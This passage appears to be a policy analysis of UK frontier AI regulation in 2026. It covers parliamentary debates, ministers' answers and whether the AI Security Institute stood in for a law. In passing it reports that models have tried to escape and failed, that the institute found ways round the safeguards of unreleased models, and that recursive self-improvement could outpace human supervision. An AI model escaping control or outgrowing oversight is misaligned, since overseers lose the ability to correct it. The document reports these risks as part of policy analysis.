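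The government replied on 20 November by stressing the continuing role of specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This was essentially the Conservatives' position in 2023. It is a reasonable reply on discrimination in hiring, which a regulator already polices, but it does not address the committee's finding that no regulator can test AI systems before release.

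The Commons business committee concentrated on the most powerful systems. It published *Guardrails for growth* in mid-November, after hearings at which former employees of AI companies said that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties discouraged staff from raising concerns. The MPs also heard that there was no reliable way to recall some models once they had been widely copied.

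The MPs listed ten gaps in Britain's protections and asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. According to SCL, they wanted a new regulator with the power to:

- require independent verification of a company's safety claims;
- pause high-risk training and testing;
- delay or prohibit a model's release;
- suspend a service whose risks nobody could control.

Kyle had promised developers in 2024 that the law would be no stricter than their voluntary code. The committee proposed much stricter rules that would apply while a company was still developing a model. A test at release would not have caught that summer's incidents, which happened inside the companies before any customer was involved.

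Under the committee's proposal, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. The institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. ControlAI had wanted the institute to both supply the evidence and enforce the limits. Like the earlier proposals to separate the tester from the regulator, the committee's arrangement would need a second body of experts. It would also mean scientists did not have to decide how much danger the public should tolerate.

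The title reflects the committee's other argument, that safeguards would help growth. The MPs used OECD estimates to calculate that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and said that firms, particularly small ones, would adopt it more readily if they trusted it. They also hoped that Britain could sell its testing expertise abroad. The £400 billion is the most that AI as a whole might add, but the committee's case for the bill depends on how much of that Britain would lose through mistrust, which is much harder to estimate.

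### Burnham abolishes DSIT

In July, Burnham abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. Most of DSIT's other work went to an enlarged business department, which shared oversight of the £500 million fund for British AI companies with the Cabinet Office. Downing Street argued that putting technology policy in the business department would make it a driver of growth.

People who had built the government's AI policy disagreed. Matt Clifford, the former prime ministerial adviser, called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste valuable time. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur. Institute for Government research put the initial cost of a new department at £15 million or more, with a much greater cost in lost productivity. Industry estimates suggested that the change could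 take up six months. Within days, peers put an urgent question to ministers, pressing them to clarify their strategy and funding for AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*).

The move had advantages for the institute, since the Cabinet Office works directly for the prime minister and handles national security. It was less helpful to the bill, because DSIT had promised the consultation and its officials had done the preparatory work. Afterwards the institute and its expertise were in the Cabinet Office, while another department was mainly responsible for relations with industry.

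Burnham later admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was extremely relieved he had done so, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Narayan warned on the day of his promotion that countries had "a narrow window to decide whether they shape AI or get shaped by it". Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that the new prime minister had inherited good tools for the job. They pointed to the institute and to the industry of more than 12,500 people that had grown up around it to check AI systems.

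### Narayan's conditions for a law

In August Narayan told Reuters that Britain might introduce binding rules if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. He did not say what would count as failure or who would decide. He also said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the main Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. A few weeks later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing, and ministers treated this as a matter for negotiation.

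By the Labour conference in late September, Narayan had a new argument. He claimed at a Politico event that Britain had already, in effect, banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

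Breese put the claim to two lawyers. John Buyers of CMS thought that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". In his view, Narayan had instead described how difficult and expensive it is to get the rights to the enormous amount of text that a frontier model needs. A developer that copies material without a licence risks a lawsuit from the owners, but it has probably not committed a crime. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing said that British courts had come closest to testing the question in Getty's case against Stability AI, which left it open.

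Narayan's argument has other weaknesses. A shortage of data centres doesn't prohibit anyone from building a model, and the government was trying to end the shortage by creating AI Growth Zones. Copyright law applies regardless of how dangerous a model is, and in 2024 ministers had wanted to relax the same copyright rules that Narayan was now presenting as a safeguard. The main weakness is that his claim was about building models in Britain. The companies in question train theirs mostly in America, and the people he was answering were worried about what those models might do to Britain.

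Narayan set out a more considered position on 12 October, in a speech at Imperial College London. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, he argued, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. This began to change when the government appointed four inspectors. He concluded that protecting people from a new technology took expert institutions as well as laws.

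He was right that a law without expert enforcement is weak. But Parliament created the inspectors through the Factory Act of 1833, which let them enter mills and make binding rules. The institute's scientists cannot enter a company or give it orders. His example therefore supports having both a law and an institution, and in 2026 Britain had only the institution.

The speech also contained his firmest promise on legislation: "We will legislate wherever necessary." He added that the government would not look to law alone, and that no single country could deal with these problems, because companies distribute increasingly capable models openly across borders. He told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but this was still advice, as it had been under Starmer and Sunak.

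### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Most of the practical measures Narayan announced that day concerned cyberattacks. Ministers planned to expand two pilot schemes that had used frontier AI to find and help fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems. They would also look for ways to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, and consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

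The bill toughens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations it covers must report a serious attack within 24 hours or face heavier fines. These duties therefore fall on the organisations that attackers might target. If an AI agent broke into a hospital supplier's network, the supplier would have to report it, but the company that built the agent would not, unless the bill covered that company for another reason, such as running a data centre in Britain.

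Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute made this objection to the October announcement, saying it contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She noted that ministers were still only considering incident reporting, which she saw as the most modest measure on offer, and that it might apply only to the victims. Her criticism was accurate. The near-miss idea would have been the most valuable part if ministers had applied it to developers, who are often the only people who know that a model has tried to escape and failed.

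Some peers proposed much stronger amendments to the bill, which would let the technology secretary's successor order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system as a last resort if it threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life. The government rejected these "kill switch" amendments. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing a system elsewhere.

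That is a good reason not to rely on such a power, but a weaker reason not to have it. Ministers could still use it against a dangerous system running in a British data centre, and the operator would have to comply. Parliament would have had to decide how certain ministers must be before they cut off a data centre that hospitals and banks also depend on.

### The institute's letter and Burnham's evidence

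On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the pace of AI development. He read from their letter the next day at his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, the group of Commons select committee chairs that questions the prime minister a few times a year. The government published the letter that afternoon.

The directors' main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human involvement. They wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development, but that how far it would go was "highly uncertain". They believed, again with great uncertainty, that if development continued in the same way, AI could improve faster than people's ability to supervise it, and that the consequences could be severe.

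In the letter, the directors said they saw "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also warned that signs of self-improvement might appear only after the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which summarised a Politico report. If that is right, a government that waits for clear evidence before it legislates may wait too long.

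The much-repeated line that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" was Burnham's own. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times attributed it to the letter from the institute's scientists, but the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows that Burnham said it after he had finished reading the passage from the letter. The scientists were more cautious than the prime minister about how near the danger was.

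Burnham then gave the committee four principles for an international agreement:

- Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Transparency: developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent verification: outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly by working inside the companies.
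- AI for good: developers aim for the greatest public benefit and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

The third is the most intrusive, but Anthropic had already proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. It would be more useful with a rule about publication. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what one evaluator had published about its use of AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether the companies would really accept the principles. Burnham answered that he had been speaking to them directly, and that some people in the industry had become worried and thought governments needed to intervene. He had spoken to Amodei and to Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis two days earlier, and planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI.

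Burnham also cited a cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline the week before. He told MPs that its speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators had not yet identified them. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of that rise may reflect better detection or more willingness to report, and Burnham did not give the underlying numbers.

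To manage all this, he announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair. The Budget had also provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million in the last Spending Review. 10 Downing Street did not say how much of this the institute would get.

Burnham's main proposal was a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he wanted G20 leaders to sign at their summit in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027, during Britain's presidency of the group. The institute would publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the Manchester summit to act.

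### What he promised to put into law

When MPs asked Burnham whether the government would introduce a frontier AI bill, he did not promise one and indicated that countries should agree common principles first. The government has set no timetable for a British law. He acknowledged that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill did not fully deal with the problem, although Business Quarter noted that it would let ministers add some requirements later. Downing Street promised to pass that bill, which was already before Parliament, and to add one amendment committing ministers to review whether the new rules should cover government services. The amendment too would put no duty on AI developers.

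Byrne welcomed the four principles and thought they echoed his committee's report. He was largely right on the substance, but the committee had asked for a domestic law backed by a regulator, and had warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

| Gap the committee named | Burnham government's position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harm or risk thresholds | The institute will propose international standards before the Miami meeting |
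| No legal power to get access to models | Burnham asks companies to work with the institute |
| No independent verification of safety claims | A principle for the Manchester Compact |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Covered in general terms by the principle of control |
| No compulsory safety assessment before release | Not in Downing Street's statement |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | A principle for the Compact; ministers are considering near-miss reporting in Britain |
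| No power to halt unsafe development or release | Government rejects the peers' "kill switch" amendments |
| Weak safeguards for models that nobody can recall | Covered in general terms by the principle of AI for good |
| Unclear liability and routes to compensation | Not in Downing Street's statement |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Not in Downing Street's statement |

There is a case for seeking an international agreement before passing a British law, because an agreement could cover models that companies train and release outside Britain's jurisdiction. Companies would also find one set of rules easier to follow than twenty. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States would have to agree. In September, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Donald Trump declared that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.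 If Burnham continues to put the agreement first, American reluctance could delay a British law as well as the Compact.

The timing is awkward even if the negotiations succeed. Mondaq did not expect another King's Speech before late 2027, so the bill the committee requested for the next session might appear at about the time of the Manchester summit. This Parliament must end by July 2029, so if ministers waited for the Compact and then consulted, they would have about 20 months to settle the details Kyle left open and get a bill through both Houses. They could move faster, because a government can introduce a bill that was not in the King's Speech.

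Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought that Burnham's timeline "could shift dramatically", judging by his first four months. In July Burnham doubted that he needed an AI minister in the Cabinet, but by the end of November he was chairing a Cabinet committee on AI. On 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks. The King was due to host a meeting on AI principles that Friday, and ministers planned to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

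## Whether the institute took the place of a law

For three years after November 2023, Britain had an institute that tested frontier models but no law that required anyone to submit them. Ritchie wrote *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister. The essay argued that Britain still needed a regulator, in reply to people who thought the institute already protected the country. Ritchie compared the institute to an excellent fire alarm in a building that still needs sprinklers and fire exits.

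The suspicion covers four separate claims, and each predicts different evidence.

| Claim | What to expect if it is true |
|---|---|
| The institute caused the delay, and without it a bill would have passed | Ministers lose interest in a bill as the institute succeeds, and give it as their reason; governments without a testing body legislate sooner |
| The institute gave ministers a reason to wait, though other causes decided the matter | Ministers point to it when pressed, mostly after they have stopped promising a bill |
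| The institute was a step towards a law | Ministers' plans for a law build on it, and legislating becomes easier as its expertise grows |
| The institute made no difference | Ministers delay when they would have delayed anyway, and could leave it out of their answers without weakening them |

The institute cannot both have caused the delay and have made no difference. The other two claims are compatible, because ministers could use the institute as a reason to wait while its staff learned what a future regulator would need to know.

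### What ministers said when asked for a law

MPs and peers kept asking about the missing bill, and the replies are the best direct evidence of how ministers used the institute. The table sorts a sample of 15 written answers on AI regulation. "Point of use" is the government's phrase for leaving AI to the regulator of the sector where it is used.

| | 25 July 2024 to 7 July 2025 | 18 July 2025 to 28 April 2026 |
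|---|---|---|
| Answers in the sample | 9 | 6 |
| Promised a frontier AI law or a consultation on one | 9 | 0 |
| Mentioned the institute | 5 | 5 |
| Said that regulation belongs at the point of use | 1 | 5 |

The sample leaves out some answers, so the proportions are rough, but selection alone could hardly produce a change this complete.

In the first period ministers usually mentioned the institute as something the law would strengthen, not as a reason to do without the law. Feryal Clark, then the junior minister for AI, wrote on 14 October 2024 that the legislation would build on the companies' voluntary commitments and expand the institute's role. Three days later she wrote that it would put the institute on a statutory footing. In January 2025 DSIT was still promising both binding requirements and a permanent institute.

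Clark's answers on legislation changed within eleven days in July 2025. On 7 July she wrote that the government would publish its consultation "later this year". On 18 July an MP asked whether ministers planned to give the institute statutory powers. She replied that expert regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, and mentioned neither a frontier law nor the institute (DSIT, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Lord Vallance, the science minister, repeated the commitment to legislate that summer, according to PoliticsHome, so the change may not reflect a single decision made in those eleven days. But no later answer in the sample promises the law.

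After Kanishka Narayan became AI minister that September, the government's answers mentioned the institute again, but in a new role. When an MP asked about progress on an AI bill, he replied on 19 January 2026 that existing rules already applied to AI and that the institute's work "complemented" them. He gave almost the same reply on 23 February, when an MP asked whether regulation was adequate. In both replies, the sentence about the institute stops at the word "frontier", without the noun that should follow. Officials had evidently copied a standard text, so the count of 15 reflects the government's agreed line rather than separate judgements.

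Narayan's answer of 28 April 2026 came closer to offering the institute instead of a law. An MP had asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop systems with dangerous offensive abilities. Narayan replied that the institute had tested over 30 models and that its findings led companies to change them before release. He did not say whether assessments should be compulsory.

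Ministers have less control over questions asked in person. The next table lists the most direct question about a law from each of nine occasions when they faced Parliament between November 2025 and July 2026.

| Date | Question | Minister's answer | Institute mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2025, Lords | Would a cross-sector bill not provide clarity? | Existing regulators already cover AI, each in its own context | No |
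| 8 January 2026, Lords | Does the sector approach give model developers a free pass? | Ministers are still working out at what level to regulate | No |
| 26 January, Lords | Why is there no consultation or draft after 18 months? | Regulators are already acting; ministers do not speculate about bills | No |
| 3 February, Lords | When will regulation of powerful models come? | Ministers will legislate "where necessary" | No |
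| 25 February, human rights committee | Why is there no approval before release, as for medicines? | Regulators enforce the rules after release, and the institute tests before it | Yes |
| 20 May, Commons | Are voluntary commitments enough? | Existing rules, new powers over chatbots, and the institute | Yes |
| 4 June, Lords | Why did ministers drop their original promise? | Regulators understand their own sectors | No |
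| 16 June, Lords | Will the institute get the power to stop a dangerous launch? | The institute tested the models; regulators know their sectors' risks | Yes |
| 16 July, Lords | Would an AI bill not resolve the inconsistencies? | The institute advises ministers, who will fill gaps if they need to | Yes |

Ministers mentioned the institute in four of the nine answers, mainly when the question was about danger or testing. When asked where the bill was, they pointed to sector regulators instead. On 26 January, the minister cited the institute in five of seven replies about superintelligence, but not in the reply about the broken promise, according to Hansard. By 16 July, ministers were also citing it when asked about legislation, in three of that day's four answers about a general AI law. In one of them, the minister called Britain "extremely fortunate" to have the institute (House of Lords).

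### The Lords debate of 4 June 2026

Lord Holmes, the Conservative peer with his own AI bill, secured a short debate on the case for a cross-sector law, in which peers cited the institute in support of different conclusions. Hansard (2026) records that Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, saw Anthropic's decision to let the institute test Mythos as proof that companies have a commercial incentive to be safe, and concluded that Britain did not need a cross-sector regulator. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, praised the institute as something Britain does well and wanted only a short law requiring existing regulators to apply common principles.

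Lord Tarassenko, who sits with no party, drew the opposite lesson from the same test. He argued that a future government that shared President Trump's view of AI could close the institute overnight, because it was only a unit within DSIT. He had written a private member's bill to make it an independent statutory body that would test models before and after release, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot that decides which private members' bills get time. Lord Watson, a Labour peer who supports ControlAI's campaign, pointed out that Anthropic had chosen to hold Mythos back, and that a company more interested in profit might not do the same.

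Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, agreed "heartily" with those who had praised the institute, and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. Harper asked her why the government had changed its mind about legislating. She answered, without mentioning the institute, that AI is a general-purpose technology and that regulators understand the sectors they oversee.

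The minister had every reason to cite the institute but gave a different explanation, which counts against the claim that the institute caused the delay. But her explanation does not account for the change, because AI was already a general-purpose technology in July 2024, and Labour had promised rules for a few developers, not for every use of AI. She was defending the new policy rather than describing how ministers had reached it, so her silence about the institute is only moderate evidence that it played no part.

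### An "appropriate starting position"

On 25 February, Narayan gave the fullest defence of doing without a law, in evidence recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, put it to him that Britain had no system of prior approval for AI as it has for medicines. He replied that AI was more like the internet than a medicine. He said the institute would assess large models before release and regulators would check companies' compliance afterwards, and he thought the combination "an appropriate starting position".

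Dame Chi Onwurah then asked Narayan about the plan to put the institute on a statutory footing. He said that its access to unreleased models was unmatched in the world, and that he saw no reason to think a change in its design would improve that access. In 2024 his department had wanted a statute to strengthen the institute, but he now treated its success without one as a reason not to pass one. This is the best evidence that the institute gave ministers a reason to wait. That reason lasted about six months, until Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing.

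Asked in August about compulsory testing, Narayan said his priority was public safety rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism", ITPro reported. Voluntary testing would reduce the need for a law if both did the same job, but the institute finds out what a model can do, while a law would determine what happens next.

The institute also took the place of a commission that some peers wanted. At least three times in 2026, peers proposed one like Mary Warnock's inquiry on human embryos, to consider what AI should be allowed to do. They distinguished this question from the institute's work on what AI can do, and no test result could answer it. On 26 January the minister replied that the institute looked at the science, worked with other researchers on the social effects, and was "bearing great fruit".

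Some ministers also made the institute sound more powerful than it was. Lord Leong told peers on 3 February that it had carried out more than 30 tests in the previous couple of months, "against clear red lines" (Hansard). Other ministers said it had tested about 30 models since it opened, and it could not have enforced a red line. People who believed him would have thought a law less urgent.

Ministers often promised to act if the evidence showed a need. The institute gave them evidence about models, but the case for a law also depended on evidence of gaps in existing law, and nobody was systematically looking for those. Onwurah asked Narayan about the analysis of such gaps that her committee's predecessor had requested in 2023. He said he had not seen a single review covering AI as a whole, and that his department had looked at online safety and found one gap there, concerning chatbots.

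### Whether the timing fits

The clearest case of ministers choosing an institute ahead of a law came under Rishi Sunak. His government told a parliamentary committee that every nation would eventually have to legislate. It said it had acted first because a British law takes about a year on average and the next models were due within six months (UK Parliament). The Conservatives lost office before they legislated.

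Without the institute, Sunak might have responded to the fears of 2023 with a narrow law, which the Commons technology committee was asking for that summer. But his government had spent the spring arguing against laws on the technology itself, and an election was due by January 2025, so he would probably have made a different announcement at Bletchley rather than passed an Act.

Labour's case is easier to judge. The institute existed both when Labour promised a law and when ministers stopped promising one, so its existence alone cannot explain the change. But its standing grew over roughly the same period that the bill declined. It gained proper access to unreleased models in late 2024, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and by that autumn had tested enough models for ministers to boast about the number.

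Trump's return to office and the copyright dispute fit the dates of the delay more closely than the institute does, and people in the Labour Party cited both to reporters at the time. In the published accounts, none of them named the institute as a reason. As Burnham prepared to take office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him, and that his advisers wanted to use it to reform public services and spread its benefits beyond London. The advisers also felt that the government was "getting a lot right on AI". The institute may have contributed to that satisfaction, but a team that wanted a frontier law could easily have found reasons to pass one.

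In April 2026 the institute had its greatest success, the evaluation of Mythos Preview. If success made a law seem unnecessary, ministers should then have lost any remaining interest in one. The Guardian reported that they instead resumed work on compulsory testing in the following months. This is rough evidence that the institute's success did not make a law seem unnecessary, although the report has no published confirmation.

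Then in September the institute lost access to some new models. If the institute had been the main reason for the lack of a law, ministers should have moved quickly towards one. Narayan's language became firmer in October, when he promised to legislate wherever necessary, but his government spent those weeks negotiating with Washington and the companies. That suggests other obstacles were the main reason for the delay. The episode lasted only about six weeks, though, and ministers may have doubted that a British law could overcome an American request.

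### Governments with different combinations

On 8 January a peer told ministers that Britain was lagging behind the EU, South Korea, Singapore and even China (Hansard). This section compares governments more narrowly, by whether they have a law for frontier developers, a public body that tests models, both, or neither.

| Place | Binding law for frontier developers | Government testing body |
|---|---|---|
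| European Union | AI Act, with duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025 | AI Office, which enforces the Act and can demand access to models |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, with safety duties for the largest models | AI Safety Institute, opened in November 2024 |
| California | Law of 2025: developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | None comparable |
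| New York | Similar law, signed in December 2025 but not yet in force | None comparable |
| Japan | None with penalties; an act of 2025 mainly promotes AI | AI Safety Institute, opened in February 2024 |
| United States, federal government | None | Institute within the Department of Commerce |
| Canada | None; the government's bill died in January 2025 | AI Safety Institute, opened in November 2024 |
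| Britain | None | AI Security Institute, opened in November 2023 |

South Korea is the most useful case because its parliament passed a law about a month after the country opened an institute. A government with a testing body can still legislate. The EU also has both, but it created the AI Office largely to enforce an Act that was nearly finished, so the office was never an alternative to a law.

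Japan, Canada and the American federal government look more like Britain, but each case has another explanation. Japan has long preferred guidance to penalties in this field. Canada's ministers introduced their bill more than two years before they opened an institute, and the bill died when the prime minister suspended Parliament. The Trump administration was hostile to regulation from the start. The cause may also run the other way, because a government that prefers voluntary cooperation will naturally want an institute rather than a regulator.

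California and New York legislated without anything like the British institute because their laws require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which a state can check without testing models itself. A law that forces companies to hand over models needs experts to test them. So the bill Peter Kyle described in opposition would have needed the institute, but Parliament could have passed a disclosure law in 2024 without one. On 3 February a peer asked Lord Leong whether ministers would copy California's requirement to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before release. He replied by talking about skills and small businesses.

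People in Parliament also misunderstood foreign examples. On 4 June Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, asked whether ministers would make testing before release compulsory "as the US has now done". The scheme under the American order was voluntary, as Lord Taylor of Warwick recognised a few minutes later when he urged ministers to go further and make a British system mandatory. In July a peer said that Australia, which had just opened its own institute, would adopt mandatory standards for AI. If it does, it will be a second country where an institute has not prevented binding rules.

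Eight cases cannot show what Britain would have done without its institute, because the governments differ in size, legal tradition, relations with Washington and whether their courts can reach the companies. South Korea's case is still enough to refute the idea that a testing institute always prevents a law. Measuring a weaker effect, such as a year's delay, would take many more cases or much more detailed records of decisions.

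### Working inside government or campaigning outside it

People in the safety community who wanted a frontier law could join the institute or campaign in public. The argument for joining is that ministers cannot regulate what their officials do not understand. Staff inside government see unreleased models and secret intelligence, and can speak to ministers when something goes wrong. Their advice also carries weight because they are not campaigners. Burnham, for example, read out the institute directors' warning to MPs.

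The argument for campaigning is that governments rarely turn knowledge into law unless somebody makes delay uncomfortable. Officials may not campaign, but outsiders can lobby MPs, organise voters, draft bills and attack a minister for breaking a promise, though they risk being shut out of private discussions. A demand to prohibit superintelligence may make ministers wary of the whole subject, or it may equally make a modest testing law look like a reasonable compromise.

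The two approaches helped each other more than this contrast suggests. On 26 January a peer pressed ministers by citing the institute's warning of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". On 16 June another said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Mythos and Fable before their launch and that Anthropic had released them anyway, and concluded that the institute needed a statutory power to delay releases (House of Lords). Without the institute's tests, campaigners would have had to rely on the companies' own statements and on predictions. At an event in Parliament in September, researchers and politicians calling for a licensing system also wanted the institute put on a statutory footing (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*).

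There are still three ways in which the institute could have weakened the case for a law from within the community.

The institute could have weakened the push for a law by hiring people who advocated one, since the AI safety community was small in 2023 and civil service rules kept recruits from speaking out. But the best-known recruits, such as Geoffrey Irving, were scientists who had not been campaigning for legislation. Some people moved in the other direction, including Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped write the Tony Blair Institute's plan for the bill. ControlAI, whose staff were never likely to join the AI Safety Institute, recruited more than 100 parliamentary supporters.

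The best answer to this is that the authority of the people speaking matters more than their number. A researcher who had broken a model's safeguards and then said on television that Britain needed a law would have been harder to dismiss than any campaigner. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic showed how much attention an insider can attract. The institute's rules may have kept such researchers from speaking publicly, though nobody can know how many. The most obvious candidate is Jade Leung, whose advice to Keir Starmer remains confidential.

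Ministers may also have avoided compulsion for fear of losing access, which they believed rested on goodwill. One told peers on 16 June that developers respected the institute, and "that is why it has early access". The Tony Blair Institute was similarly wary of threatening developers when it advised against a rushed law.

The evidence against this is that ministers kept promising a law throughout the year in which access improved most. In its reply to the Commons technology committee, the government said a statutory footing was meant to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration" with developers (SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). That wording suggests that even the planned law might have left the companies free to refuse. Concern about access may therefore have weakened the bill more than it delayed it.

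Whether companies would still have given the institute access under a law is the hardest of the three questions to judge. To keep companies open with the testers, Ritchie would strictly limit what the institute could share with a separate regulator, as happens in financial services. He notes that companies already trust the institute not to pass their secrets to the competition and communications regulators. He also worries about relying on goodwill. Companies now get a useful service free, but as models become more dangerous they may be less keen to hear about a risk, because knowing about it could expose them to negligence claims.

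The difficulty with his proposal is that a company can obey a law grudgingly. It could supply the version of the model that the regulations specify, on the last permitted day, and stop the informal conversations and extra help that make testing productive. Strict limits on sharing would also deny the regulator the evidence it most needed. A good law could require early access and a version without safeguards, but it could not easily require candour. Companies that sell in Britain would probably have kept submitting models but volunteered less. Goodwill failed in September 2026 even without a law, so the goodwill that ministers were protecting by avoiding one was not very secure.

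### How far each claim holds

The institute probably did not cause the delay, and confidence in this is fairly high for Labour. Ministers promised a law when the institute already existed, the people who explained the delay gave other reasons, and losing access did not bring a bill back. The judgement is less certain for Sunak's government, which openly acted first and left legislation for later, though it probably would not have legislated in the time it had.

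The claim that the institute gave ministers a reason to wait has the best support. From the autumn of 2025 they used it to reassure people who asked about danger, and Narayan used its access to argue against changing its legal status. It is almost certain that ministers used the institute this way, but much less certain that this lengthened the delay, since without it they could have relied entirely on sector regulators, as they often did anyway. The institute probably made waiting more comfortable and easier to defend, and it may have added some months to the delay in 2026, when the other reasons for waiting were weaker.

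The institute was also a step towards a law, but only in that it built abilities a law would need. There is good reason to think so, because the business committee's proposed regulator and Tarassenko's bill both depend on its expertise. There is little sign that it has made a law more likely to pass soon. Ministers' promises faded while its expertise grew, and the renewed work on compulsory testing lapsed. A bill before the next election, due by August 2029, that gave the institute a legal right of access would be strong evidence that it was a step towards a law. A bill that required only published safety plans would be weak evidence.

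The institute made almost no difference while the bill was stalling, up to the summer of 2025, but it probably mattered after that. Without it, ministers would have had no answer of their own when peers asked who was checking Mythos, and peers who wanted a law would have had less evidence to quote to ministers. Confidence in this is moderate, because the first effect eased the pressure for a law, the second added to it, and nobody outside government can tell which was larger.
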